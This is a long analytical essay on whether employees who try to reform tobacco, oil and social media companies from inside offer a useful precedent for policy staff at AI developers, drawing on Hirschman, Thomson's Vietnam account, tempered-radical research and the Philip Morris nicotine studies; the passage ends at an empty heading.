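# Reformers inside tobacco, oil and social media companies as precedent for AI policy staff

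## Reformers inside firms and the argument from past industries

An internal reformer is an employee who stays at a company partly to reduce the harm it does. Tobacco, oil and social media companies have all employed such people, and AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, employ them now. Some work in policy jobs, where they write usage rules, research governance, manage safety commitments or deal with governments. People who doubt the value of these jobs often point to the older industries, where insiders also meant well but tobacco companies kept selling cigarettes. The comparison's relevance to AI policy staff depends on what the earlier reformers had the power to do and why they fell short.

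The definition includes "partly" because a reformer also draws a salary, may enjoy the work and may think well of the company on the whole. The nearest scholarly term is "tempered radical", which Meyerson and Scully use in *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change* for people committed both to their organisation and to a cause at odds with its dominant culture. Internal reformers are a slightly wider group because they include people who stay to limit the damage without feeling any attachment to their employer.

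### Whistleblowers, compliance officers and lobbyists

A whistleblower discloses internal evidence to a regulator, legislature, court or journalist. Some scholars use the term more broadly to include reports to one's own manager. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting*, a guide to research on business ethics, distinguishes the two and says that in the great majority of cases employees report internally and don't want bad publicity for the organisation. Outside disclosure tends to come later, after the company has punished or discouraged internal reports, so whistleblowers are often people who first tried to reform the company from inside.

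A compliance officer works to a legal standard. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's guidelines (2013) call on an organisation to set standards that prevent and detect criminal conduct, and to put specific individuals in day-to-day charge of the compliance programme. Selling cigarettes was legal, so a compliance officer at a tobacco company could have done that job perfectly without reducing the number of lung cancers.

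Lobbyists speak to officials on behalf of an employer or client. The U.S. Senate's text of the *Lobbying Disclosure Act* defines a lobbyist as anyone paid for services that include more than one lobbying contact, unless lobbying activities take up less than 20 percent of the time that person spends on the client's work over three months. Background research counts as lobbying activity if the researcher, when doing it, intends it for use in such contacts.

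One person can pass through several of these roles. A governance researcher at an AI developer who argues in meetings for a stricter test before release is only an internal reformer. If she then writes a briefing for colleagues to use with a senator's staff, she is doing lobbying activity, but she legally becomes a lobbyist only once she has made lobbying contacts of her own and the work takes up a fifth of her time. If her managers conceal a test result and she takes it to a regulator, she becomes a whistleblower, and if a statute protects her disclosure, it does not count as a lobbying contact.

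### Four kinds of policy staff

Product policy and trust and safety staff decide what customers may do with a model that others have already decided to build. OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) describes teams that define usage policies, monitor how people use the models and how the models behave, act against violations, and pass what they learn to the safety teams upstream. These staff make many decisions, most of them small, such as whether to allow a type of request or close an account.

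Governance researchers study how companies and governments should manage AI, such as what tests should precede a release or what a law should require. They decide almost nothing directly, and instead have influence through the wording of company policies, the evidence the company chooses to publish, and the arguments their colleagues take to legislators. This dependence on the company has drawn criticism. A chapter in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) argues that technology companies steer the wider debate on ethics by funding research that favours their agendas and by choosing whose ideas to highlight, including whom they bring into their own ethics programmes.

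The staff who oversee safety commitments are closest to the decision whether to release a model. Under the 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts, interprets the policy and receives staff reports of noncompliance. The officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. The group's advice can range from approving a deployment to asking for more evaluation or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI also has a head of preparedness.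 When the company advertised the post in December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that its duties included setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needs further safeguards or restrictions.

Government affairs staff deal with legislators, regulators and ministries. They influence which bills the company supports, which amendments it requests and what officials hear about the risks. Only some are lobbyists in the legal sense. Their work can also bear on the safety commitments. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to what competitors are doing, its policy requires it to describe publicly the steps it took to encourage regulation, including its engagement with policymakers.

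### Tobacco, oil and social media

Cigarettes cause lung cancer, heart disease and other fatal illnesses, and nicotine keeps smokers buying them. Epidemiologists published strong evidence on lung cancer in 1950. Internal papers disclosed in later lawsuits show that company scientists were taking the link seriously within a few years, but manufacturers publicly disputed it for decades. The insiders who hoped to change things were mainly researchers, who wanted to find what made the smoke dangerous and remove it.

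By the late 1970s, Exxon's scientists had warned managers that carbon dioxide from burning oil and gas warms the climate. The industry's hopeful insiders also included managers and engineers who wanted their companies to move into cleaner energy. BP's climate pledges later raised that hope and then disappointed it.

The extent of the harm from social media is more contested. The charges include the spread of hatred and falsehood, organised manipulation, and damage to teenagers' mental health. The companies learned much of what they know by studying their own users, and outsiders learned some of it in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data scientist, revealed company research. According to Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, this research showed the platform amplifying hate, misinformation and political unrest. Many of the would-be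 reformers worked on integrity teams, which combat abuse, manipulation and harmful content.

### The argument from precedent

People who worry about AI have drawn the comparison for years. In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined oil companies and environmental campaigners going to the same parties as members of one happy community, and remarked that AI safety already worked that way: two of the biggest safety teams sat inside DeepMind and OpenAI. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a forum post about AI companies, goes further. Its author argues that managers can order staff to do research they never signed up for, and that a serious-looking safety effort helps a company recruit idealistic people to build more capable systems. Neither text sets out the inference from older industries in full. Stated as steps, it goes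 roughly like this:

1. Some employees of tobacco, oil and social media companies aimed to reduce the harm, and had certain levers for doing so, such as research findings, internal argument and a say in product design.
2. They mostly failed, for certain reasons: executives kept the final decision, and the harmful product was also the one that earned the money.
3. Those reasons hold at AI developers.
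4. So AI policy staff should expect to fail, mostly, as well.

Premise 1 needs support from documents written at the time, because a person who has left a disgraced company has every reason to remember having objected. A memo from before the scandal is better evidence than a memoir from after it. The premise also needs evidence of what powers the reformers had. If nobody at an oil company could hold up a project on climate grounds, we can learn little from the oil cases about an officer who must sign off on a release.

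Premise 2 combines a claim about how often reformers failed with an explanation of why. The first claim requires some idea of how many people tried. It also requires a definition of failure, since a company can go on doing harm but do less of it than it would have done without the reformer. Testing the explanation requires comparing cases where revenue was at stake with cases where it wasn't. If reformers did just as badly when no revenue was at stake, then revenue doesn't explain their failure, and reformers would have no better chance at an AI developer with different finances.

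Evidence on premise 3 has to come from AI work itself. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies or had done so within the previous three years. These employees had far more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them, because fixes, unlike measurements, often disrupt launch dates. One company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, yet it told an applied scientist brought in three months before a major launch, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Product teams did respond to appeals to coming regulation or product quality, but they rarely gave other concerns priority.

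Other studies found a broadly similar pattern. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), based on 25 interviews and observation of industry workshops, found that colleagues mostly welcomed the goals of ethics staff, but that the staff still met friction when they tried to put those goals into practice. The paper describes this gap as decoupling, in which a company formally adopts a policy but its practice, or the result the policy was meant to bring, stays unchanged. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020) describes a workshop in which practitioners recommended a power of veto at many levels, from individual employees to board members, and noted that outside groups can press a company more freely than employees who fear repercussions.

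This is decent evidence for premise 3, with two weaknesses. First, the interviewees came from technology companies in general, not specifically from the policy teams of AI developers, and many worked on matters such as fairness metrics. Second, several did not want the power they lacked. They saw their role as supplying accurate information and thought product managers should decide, which makes them poor examples of thwarted reformers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces the post of Responsible Scaling Officer back to the first version of Anthropic's policy. On paper, the officer has something near the veto sought at the 2020 workshop, while OpenAI's advisory group has less formal power. But a written power is weak evidence until somebody uses it against a chief executive's wishes, and we can't infer from the older cases how often that will happen.

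Even if the conclusion is sound, it is only a forecast about success rates. It doesn't settle whether anyone should take the job, because a small chance of preventing a very large harm may justify devoting a career to it. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post advising against work at the leading AI companies, expresses doubt that one extra researcher would substantially improve the odds, even one who resisted the incentives there. A participant in *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked*, a forum exchange on the same question, agreed that safety researchers with other good options should avoid a purely ceremonial role at a big company, but hesitated to conclude that nobody should accept one. The two disagree about how much a single employee can change at an AI company today, the same question that premise 2 addresses for past industries.

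### Who gets into the record

The evidence for premise 2 is also skewed toward failures, and more case studies of the usual kind won't fix that. Reformers who fail sometimes resign in public, testify or write memoirs. Successes are harder to see because the harm never happens and the reformer usually keeps working at the company under a confidentiality agreement. Ahlawat and her co-authors encountered this problem as insiders. Even when an ethics team got a product changed, the team found it hard to evaluate the harm it had averted, and so hard to defend its budget.

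Uneven reporting can greatly distort the apparent success rate. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of 100 reformers succeed. If half of the failures leave a public account but only a tenth of the successes do, the record will contain 35 failures and 3 successes, and a reader will estimate a success rate of 8 percent instead of 30. Nobody knows the real figures.

Abdalla made one of the few attempts at a systematic count by searching US newspapers for actions by workers at Google and Microsoft. He found 11,859 articles, read 1,201 of them in full and kept 154, which yielded 153 actions. Anonymous leaks and other whistleblowing to the media made up 22 percent, passive internal protests such as petitions another 22 percent, and lawsuits 16 percent. His method shows why counting is difficult, because a dataset built from news reports misses informal persuasion, such as an engineer talking a product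 manager out of a bad idea. Abdalla also says he could not correct for the bias introduced by editors' choices about what to report.

The reformers who wrote no memoirs may include some who succeeded, but plenty must have given up quietly and moved to another team. Companies advertise the programmes that make them look good, and somebody who achieved nothing can also point to a disaster that did not occur. The choice of industries introduces a further bias, since tobacco, oil and social media serve as precedents because their harms became notorious. If insiders somewhere corrected a dangerous product early, few people would now think of citing their company.

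Three sorts of evidence partly avoid this problem. Court archives are the best for the older industries, because litigation forces companies to hand over internal papers, including memos by people who never went public. These archives have gaps because lawyers ask for what helps their case, and companies that are never sued leave no such archive.

Internal experiments can measure how much harm a change prevents. A company can try the change on a random share of its users and compare them with the rest. Some of the ethics teams in the 2024 interviews had built measures of fairness or toxicity into their employers' testing systems for this purpose. Whether the company then adopts the change shows how its leadership responded to a known benefit. This method works for frequent, measurable harms but not for a rare catastrophe.

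Success is easier to trace when both a company's plan and its reversal are public. Google cancelled Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and did not renew Project Maven, a military contract. Abdalla counts both as wins for worker action. But employees fought both projects openly, so the cases are better evidence about protest than about quiet persuasion. Abdalla also reports that companies have since adapted by retaliating more and by adding contract clauses that rule out cancellation under pressure from workers.

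AI developers are already producing some of this evidence, though outsiders will see only part of it. Anthropic's policy commits the company to document every noncompliance report, update its board quarterly and commission a third-party review of its procedures about once a year. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists shortfalls from the policy's first year, including a round of evaluations that finished three days late and some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. These lapses are small, and the company chose which to publish. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 did not name the members of the Safety Advisory Group, so outsiders cannot tell from it who could object to a release.

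## Exit, voice, loyalty and tempered radicals

An employee who dislikes what her company is doing can leave, object or keep quiet. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and objecting "voice", and examined how they affect each other in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book on how firms, organisations and states respond to decline. Economists already knew a good deal about exit, since competition depends on customers switching to rivals. Political scientists knew about campaigns, lobbying and protest, but tended to assume that anyone who didn't speak up had acquiesced. Hirschman pointed out that members can also leave a badly led union and that dissatisfied customers can also complain.

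Many of Hirschman's examples concern customers and members, so the theory needs a little adjustment to fit employees. When an employee leaves, the company loses her work instead of a sale, and she loses a salary. The theory otherwise works in much the same way.

### What managers learn

Managers learn from exit that something is wrong, but not what it is. If four people leave a policy team of twelve in a year, the cause could be low pay, a bad manager or a moral objection to the product, and polite resignation letters may not reveal which. Voice supplies the missing detail. An employee who writes a memo arguing that the testing period before a release is too short identifies both a fault and a remedy. But managers can ignore a memo without consequence, while four vacancies soon become a problem for them.

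Hirschman thought that voice works better with a credible threat of exit. For the threat to count, managers have to believe that the employee would really leave, want to keep her, and believe that she would stay if they gave way. If she plans to leave regardless, her threat gives them no reason to concede. At AI developers, where skilled researchers are scarce, some employees can meet all three conditions, though policy staff may be easier to replace.

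But an easy exit also makes voice less attractive. Complaining takes time and goodwill and often fails, so a person with a good alternative may leave instead. Hirschman had puzzled over why the Nigerian railway performed badly even though trucks competed with it for freight. Shippers who could switch to trucks did so. Public funds helped cover the lost revenue, and the railway's managers no longer heard from the customers who would have complained most.

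This happens because the people who leave first are often those who care most. A price rise first drives away buyers who barely thought the product worth the money, but a fall in quality may first drive away those who valued quality most and would have complained most if they had stayed. If an AI developer loosens its safety commitments, the employees who joined because of those commitments have the strongest reason to resign. Those who remain mind less on average, so the next loosening meets fewer objections, and then a few more people leave. A policy team can stop objecting in this way without anyone threatening or persuading its members. An outsider who later found no record of dissent could easily conclude that the staff had agreed all along.

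### Loyalty and shared harms

Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that delays exit. The delay can be useful because it keeps the people who care most inside long enough to try voice. Managers also take a loyal employee's threat to leave more seriously, since they know she doesn't make it lightly. But if she is so loyal that she can't imagine leaving, her managers will work that out and her threat will have no effect. Some loyal people also fail to notice that the organization is declining.

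Leaving doesn't always get a person away from the problem. A customer who changes brands of toothpaste is done with the old one, but parents who move their child to a private school still live among people whom the public school educated, well or badly. A person in the parents' position can stop taking part in the harm but can't escape its effects, so she still has a stake in what the organisation does. That gives her a reason to stay for as long as objecting has some chance of success. If she does leave, she has a reason to explain why in public and keep up the pressure from outside, which makes her exit a kind of voice.

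Few employers fit this description as well as AI developers, at least if the reformers are right about the danger. A tobacco scientist who resigned and didn't smoke escaped most of the risk from cigarettes, but a policy researcher who fears that advanced AI will cause a global catastrophe would face it wherever she worked.

Hirschman argued that if an organisation does more harm as it deteriorates, the case for staying to prevent something worse also grows. An employee who decided not to resign over a small breach will find it harder to resign over a large one, because by then more seems to depend on having somebody sensible inside. He had in mind the American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in their posts, and he partly defended them. When a state can do enormous damage, he argued, it may help if some of its more enlightened officials are too spineless to resign, because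 they will still be there when the worst crisis comes, though he expected there to be more such officials than needed.

### The domestication of dissenters

Hirschman's account of those officials drew on James Thomson, who had been one of them. According to the Overseas Press Club of America, Thomson was special assistant to three senior State Department officials from 1961 to 1964, then spent two years on the National Security Council staff. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), he asked why able and well-meaning people had produced such a damaging policy. Part of his answer was that the government had doubters, and their colleagues made them feel at home.

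Thomson called this "the domestication of dissenters" and traced it to the dissenters' wish to stay in government and everybody else's wish for a clear conscience. When George Ball, the Undersecretary of State, began to express doubts about Vietnam, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate. As the war escalated, they periodically asked him to state his objections. Thomson assumed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right, while the others felt they had given the opposing case a full hearing. President Johnson reportedly greeted Bill Moyers, another doubter, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he had felt dignified and accepted when his own White House superior called him his "favorite dove".

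Hirschman added that this treatment works because once a dissenter becomes the official devil's advocate, everybody knows in advance what he will say and can discount it. By contrast, if a colleague who normally supports the policy objects to it, people may stop and ask what has changed.

Thomson also described an "effectiveness" trap. A bureaucrat's most valuable asset is his reputation for being effective, and he can lose it by fighting too often. So he gives way on today's issue to keep his influence for a later one, and he reasons the same way when that one arrives. Resigning looks even worse, because it gives up the small chance of preventing something bad, and American officials have no parliamentary backbench to retreat to. Wishful thinking also made it easier to stay. Through the first year or so of the bombing, many of the doubters believed there would surely be a peace conference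 within six months, so each decision to stay looked short-term.

The doubters' superiors had them soothe the critics, thinking they were the best people for the job because they shared the critics' worries. Thomson's senior colleague on East Asia at the White House, who had dealt with Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his working days drafting replies to important opponents, writing conciliatory language for speeches, and meeting delegations of Quakers, clergymen, academics and housewives. In September 1965 Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and he fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

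Thomson also observed that the more sensitive an issue became and the higher it rose, the more completely experts lost it to harassed senior generalists. Policy staff at AI developers have reason to worry about the same thing. A governance researcher might influence dozens of minor rules but be excluded when the chief executive decides whether to release the company's most capable model.

This account comes from a single participant, Thomson, who had left the government and opposed its policy, so it calls for some caution. It is more credible because he doesn't flatter himself. He also concedes that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left sooner, though this can't be tested. Ball could argue against an escalation but had no formal power to hold one up, which is an important difference from AI jobs where an officer must sign off on a release.

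### Ten reviewers

An invented example illustrates the trade-off between exit and voice. Ten people review a planned release at an AI developer, and six object. The company reopens a decision only if at least five reviewers object, so six is enough. But two of the six resign in protest before the panel registers its objections. The table shows what happens under that rule, and what would happen if the company instead required objections from half the panel.

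| Situation | Reviewers | Objectors | Reopens if the rule is five? | Reopens if the rule is half? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody resigns | 10 | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| One objector resigns | 9 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Two objectors resign | 8 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Two resign and their replacements don't object | 10 | 4 | No | No |

The objection could still have succeeded after one resignation, because five objectors would have been enough, but it fails when two people resign. Neither may realise this, because each can truthfully say that the panel had one more objector than it needed.

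New hires could make up for the loss. If the company hired two replacements from the same sort of people as before, each with a 60 percent chance of objecting, the chance of gaining at least one objector, and so getting back to five, would be 84 percent. But managers who have just been through a protest may hire more carefully, and worried candidates may stop applying. If each replacement has only a 20 percent chance of objecting, the chance of getting back to five falls to 36 percent.

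Suppose the seats stay empty and the company changes its plans in 40 percent of the cases that reopen. By leaving early, the two resigners gave up a 40 percent chance of a safer release, which the news coverage now has to restore. The coverage might embarrass the leadership into changing course, or it might persuade one of the four remaining reviewers who saw no problem, which would bring the count back to five. If each of those four has an independent 16 percent chance of changing sides, the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent, and the overall chance of a safer release is 20 percent. The publicity would fully restore the lost chance only if it also made managers take the reopened decision more seriously, so that they changed their plans 80 percent of the time.

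The loss also extends to later decisions. If the panel would have reviewed five such releases before anyone filled the empty seats, with the same six people objecting each time, the expected loss is two changed decisions. A week of headlines has to make up for both, which it might do if it led to a new law or a permanent change in how the company approves releases. The four objectors who stayed also have less reason to speak. They know that four objections are too few, and they may still lose their managers' goodwill by objecting, so one or two of them may leave as well.

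Much of this loss is avoidable. If the two had objected, waited for the decision to reopen and resigned only after the company went ahead anyway, they would have lost nothing on this release. They could also have used the second discussion, when a threat to leave would have been most effective, to tell managers they were ready to resign. Real companies seldom count objections so mechanically, but an executive who would overrule one worried reviewer may well hesitate to overrule six.

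### How tempered radicals operate

Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully studied people who spend years inside an organisation without resigning or openly rebelling. In their 1995 paper, *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change*, they treat the tempered radical's commitments to her employer and to her cause as equally genuine. Her ambivalence creates difficulties for her but also gives her opportunities that a wholehearted insider or outsider wouldn't have.

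The paper draws on interviews, conversations, personal reflections and archival reports. This evidence is suited to describing what such people do and what it is like, but it can't establish how often their tactics succeed.

Meyerson and Scully describe four main strategies for tempered radicals. The first is to pursue small wins, limited changes that a person can complete, such as adding one test to a release checklist. A small win risks little, and attempting it reveals who will help and who will resist. The second is to act locally, dealing with whatever comes up in their own meetings and teams without waiting for a large programme. The third is to learn to speak two languages, using the organisation's terms to argue their case at work and the cause's terms with people who share it. The fourth is to maintain ties with outside allies, who give them information and support and remind them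 why they wanted the change.

*Tempered Radicalism*, a briefing for a wider readership, gives two cases. Jennifer Donaldson, a senior manager at a medical equipment company, was the only woman at her level, and meetings with her colleagues were shouting contests. When the men talked over her, she told them she wouldn't waste her time there unless people started to listen to each other. The president thanked her and promised to run better meetings, and several of the men admitted they had hated the shouting too. Elsa Jackson, a Jamaican marketing executive at a cosmetics company, worried that its advertisements alienated Caribbean women by portraying them as housekeepers and nannies. She rehearsed her complaint with trusted colleagues in another department before taking it to the advertising group. The company quickly withdrew several campaigns, and the group recruited a woman of colour.

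These cases illustrate the method well, but neither reformer asked her employer to give up something that made a lot of money. Donaldson's colleagues already disliked the meetings, and Jackson asked a company to stop insulting people who might buy its cosmetics. A tobacco chemist or an AI policy employee who objects to the main product has a harder job, and two success stories don't show whether the same tactics would work for her.

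Tempered radicals risk co-optation, isolation and charges of hypocrisy. An organisation co-opts a critic by absorbing her so that she no longer threatens its plans, often by giving her status and a stake in its success. She becomes isolated when she fully belongs neither with her colleagues nor with her friends outside. Both groups can accuse her of hypocrisy, because colleagues doubt her loyalty and friends outside suspect that she has sold out.

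Co-optation can happen without any decision to give in. *Tempered Radicalism* describes a woman who wondered whether to lobby for on-site child care now or wait until she was more senior. She might miss a promotion if she spoke early, but she might also wait too long. Thomson's effectiveness trap works the same way. The briefing adds that as women learn to be insiders, they may become less likely to use their hard-won position to press for broader change. Ambivalence is also uncomfortable, and people try to escape it by leaving or by assimilating, which gradually erodes their objections.

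Employers sometimes fund internal activist groups on condition that they stay within limits the company finds acceptable, according to Faunalytics' *Insider Activism*, a summary of a report for animal advocates. The most common tactics are mild, such as talking to colleagues, sharing other people's opinions on social media, posting on company forums and contacting human resources. More disruptive action could get insiders sacked or sued, which is one reason to work with outside groups that don't run the same risk. Insiders can tell these groups who really makes a decision, and the groups can put pressure on that person. The report found that, apart from campaigns over working conditions, insiders had most success with environmental practices, though how much they had achieved overall was unknown.

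Meyerson later arranged the tactics along a range. At the quiet end, people resist through small acts of self-expression, such as declining to laugh at a joke. Further along, they turn a personal slight into a discussion of the norm behind it, negotiate over particular disputes, and build on small wins. At the far end, they organise colleagues for collective action. Patience is therefore not always the right tactic, although the word "tempered" can suggest that it is. Someone who has spent five years at the quiet end without result can still try most of the other tactics before she resigns.

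In 1993 the management scholars Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford described a related activity, issue selling, in which an employee below the top tries to get senior managers to pay attention to a problem. Her success depends largely on how she presents the issue, whom she involves and when she raises it. The AI ethics staff whom Ahlawat and her colleagues interviewed were selling issues when they appealed to coming regulation or product quality.

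Selling an issue in this way has drawbacks. If a reformer persuades managers to adopt a safety test by arguing that a law will soon require it, they may drop the test when the law fails to pass. There is also little business case for addressing some dangers. A small chance of a catastrophe that would mainly harm people outside the company is hard to present as a threat to next year's revenue, however good the reformer's timing.

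### When small wins keep a reformer in place

A policy employee at an AI developer could have two fairly successful years in which she gets a dangerous category of requests blocked, persuades her managers to publish an evaluation they would have kept private, and adds a week to the testing of one model. Over the same period, the company could abandon a promise to hold back models that fail certain tests and release more capable models at shorter intervals. Despite her successes, the company would have moved steadily towards the outcome she joined to prevent.

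She could reply that the company should be compared with what it would have been without her, not with what it was two years ago. If its expected harm was 100 units when she joined and is 160 now, but would have been 165 without her changes, then her wins have prevented 5 units of harm even though the total has risen by 60. This reply is good but incomplete, because her list of wins leaves out whatever her ordinary work adds to the company's success, any reassurance her presence gives to a regulator, and the good she could have done in another job. If these come to more than 5 units, she should have left.

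Hirschman's theory suggests that she is likely to mistake almost anything that happens for a reason to stay, because she will take wins as evidence that voice works and setbacks as evidence that the company needs her more than ever. Meyerson and Scully help to explain how a person lives with the strain of staying, but they don't give her a point at which to stop. Small wins are meant to build on one another, but hers may not, because blocking one category of requests does little to help the next person who wants to delay a release.

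If Thomson had won his question mark, the pamphlet would have looked a little more open-minded, but the bombing would have gone on. Our imaginary employee's extra week of testing restricts the company if a bad result can postpone the launch. If nothing can move the launch date, the extra week is not worth much more than the question mark.

As a precaution, she could write down in advance what would make her leave and give the list to a friend outside the company. The conditions should concern the company's overall direction, such as a release that goes ahead despite a failed safety test. "I'll go when I stop winning anything" is a poor condition because a company can easily supply a small win every few months. A fixed rule could also remove her just before the crisis in which she would have been most useful. She might therefore promise only to reconsider the job with her friend, rather than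 to resign, when the company meets one of the conditions. That is a weaker commitment, but it at least involves somebody who has no salary or status at stake.

### Telling a tempered radical from a co-opted one

On an ordinary day the two behave alike. Both choose their battles, put things in the company's language and stay on good terms with managers. Even their results may not separate them, since a sincere reformer can lose every important fight and a co-opted one can collect wins that the company was happy to grant. It is more informative to look at how a person's conduct changes over several years:

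- Whether her objections still concern the main product. If she once argued about release decisions and now argues only about the wording of blog posts, she has probably given up the larger fight.
- Whether her objections keep pace with the company's conduct. Dated memos are the best evidence here. Milder memos in a worsening company suggest co-optation, although she may simply have moved the argument into conversations that leave no record.
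- How she describes the problem to people who share her cause. A tempered radical has two languages. If she uses the company's phrases with old friends as well, she may have lost one of them.
- Who sets the limits of her work. A staff group that depends on the company's money and avoids the subjects its managers dislike is in a weak position, whatever its members privately believe.
- What she did when the company crossed a line she had drawn beforehand. Drawing a new line once might be a reasonable change of mind, but drawing a third or fourth is hard to explain in that way.

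Outsiders can see very little of this. A colleague, a friend or the reformer herself could check most of it.

George Ball does well by these standards. He objected to the central policy, repeatedly and to the people in charge of it, and he left in the autumn of 1966. It would be unfair to call him co-opted, but his colleagues still neutralised his dissent by scheduling time for it. An AI developer could do the same to a policy team whose members had kept all their convictions, by inviting them to speak before each release, thanking them, and releasing the model on the planned date. One would have to count how many releases the company delayed or altered after the team had spoken to detect this, because interviewing the team about its beliefs wouldn't reveal it.

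## Company scientists and control over what they find

Unlike George Ball, a scientist who studies her employer's product has evidence that her colleagues can't dismiss as mere opinion. But the power to study a harm is separate from the powers to publish the findings and to make the company act on them. Companies have often given scientists the power to study and kept the other two for executives and lawyers. They can use the research to plan for regulation, defend against lawsuits and improve their products without showing the results to anyone outside.

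### Nicotine and the rats at Philip Morris

In April 1980 Philip Morris hired the psychologist Victor DeNoble to set up a laboratory in Richmond, Virginia. The company wanted a substitute that would keep nicotine's rewarding effect on the brain without harming the heart. DeNoble testified in the US government's lawsuit against the company that he took the job because a tobacco company seemed to be asking him to make its product safer (*Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*).

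He and his colleague Paul Mele adapted a standard test of whether a drug is rewarding. They put each rat in a chamber with one lever that pumped nicotine into its vein and another that did nothing. Earlier researchers had used food to encourage pressing, which made it hard to tell what effect the nicotine had. DeNoble and Mele managed without food by delivering each dose in three or four seconds instead of 11 to 13. The rats pressed for nicotine for as long as it was available, and pressed more often when the dose was smaller.

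The two scientists then gave some rats a drug that blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, and those rats did not press for nicotine. Rats given a drug that blocks its effects elsewhere in the body kept pressing, so the reward came from the brain. Rats worked less hard for nicotine than for cocaine, and DeNoble told managers that the test alone didn't prove addiction. But the National Institute on Drug Abuse used the same test to judge whether people might abuse a drug.

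Philip Morris let DeNoble submit the paper in January 1983, after a review that went up to the legal department in New York. The journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted it and planned to print it that September. In July his managers told him to withdraw it. He thought one of them had said that the New York office was worried about the timing. The company's decisions on his laboratory's other work followed a pattern:

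| Finding in rats | What Philip Morris decided |
|---|---|
| Nicotine injections cause a type of collapse | Allowed a general paper in 1981 |
| Particular sites in the brain cause the collapse | Refused permission to publish |
| Rats press a lever to get nicotine | Approved the paper, then made DeNoble withdraw it |
| Rats build up a tolerance to nicotine | Refused permission to publish |
| Rats' behaviour doesn't change when nicotine stops | Encouraged publication |
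| Acetaldehyde, also in smoke, strengthens nicotine's reward | Kept the work confidential and gave the chemical a code name |

Managers encouraged DeNoble to publish only one result, which suggested that nicotine doesn't cause physical dependence. In a 1983 memo recommending DeNoble's promotion, his manager called this result the most important for the company and the industry. A company that publishes selectively in this way can mislead readers even if every result it publishes is true. Managers also asked DeNoble to review public health bodies' statements that smoking was addictive, and to write as if he were an outside academic who had never seen the company's data.

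DeNoble had even less power over what the company did. When he presented the work in New York in 1982, an executive asked him why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever". In November 1983 the company's president watched the rats and asked whether this meant that nicotine was addictive. A company lawyer told DeNoble not to answer. On 5 April 1984 DeNoble's manager congratulated him, told him to kill the animals and closed the laboratory. He was told this was because the research conflicted with the industry's position in litigation.

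Executives had been more enthusiastic about acetaldehyde. They asked which ratio of acetaldehyde to nicotine the rats found most rewarding, and at one meeting they discussed using that ratio in a product to launch in South America. DeNoble didn't know of any cigarette that used his results. But the same experiment could have helped the company make cigarettes either more or less addictive, and he had no say in which.

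After he left, he still wasn't free to publish because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with no end date. Philip Morris refused permission in 1985. He and Mele went ahead in 1986, presenting some results at conferences and sending two papers to the journal. After a company lawyer threatened action, they withdrew the lever-pressing paper for the second time, but the paper on brain sites had already gone to press.

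The public learned of the withdrawn study in March 1994, when the head of the Food and Drug Administration disclosed its existence at a congressional hearing. Henry Waxman, the subcommittee's chairman, then released the study (Los Angeles Times, 1994). DeNoble and Mele testified the following month. A Philip Morris vice president responded that DeNoble had changed his opinions over time and made the findings sound more dramatic (Los Angeles Times, 1994). The company also denied having censored his research in general and pointed out that it had let him publish some studies of nicotine (Deseret News, *Firm forced withdrawal of 83 study on nicotine*).

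The company had allowed some papers, and DeNoble's early memos were cautious about addiction. But besides his memory of the refusals, the court had the company's 1985 refusal and its lawyer's two letters from 1986.

### Research under legal privilege

In American law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. A related rule protects "work product", the material that lawyers prepare for expected litigation. Neither rule protects the underlying facts. If a scientist tells a lawyer how often a rat pressed a lever, the other side in a lawsuit can still ask how often the rat pressed it. But a company can keep a lot of research hidden by having lawyers commission it, receive the reports and decide what the scientists write down.

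In early 1983, soon after DeNoble's New York presentation, several lawyers came to his laboratory to review and copy his documents, and they stayed for about six months. SourceWatch's *Attorney Work Product For Use of Counsel Only* describes a document headed "Attorney Work Product", in which an outside law firm, Shook, Hardy and Bacon, analysed his and Mele's studies for Philip Morris. A company can properly keep a lawyer's opinion of a study confidential, but it abuses that protection when it uses the lawyer to conceal the study itself. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler, who decided the government's case, found that tobacco companies had improperly claimed privilege to keep research from coming out.

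The lawyers had reason to worry that plaintiffs would present a search for a less harmful nicotine as an admission that cigarettes were addictive and dangerous, which the industry had denied for decades (Los Angeles Times, 1994). A company that fights every claim of harm therefore has a legal reason to avoid research that might reduce the harm. AI developers could face similar pressure as lawsuits against them multiply. An employee who learns that a safety study must now go through the legal department should ask whether the lawyers are advising on it or controlling it.

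### Exxon's accurate forecasts

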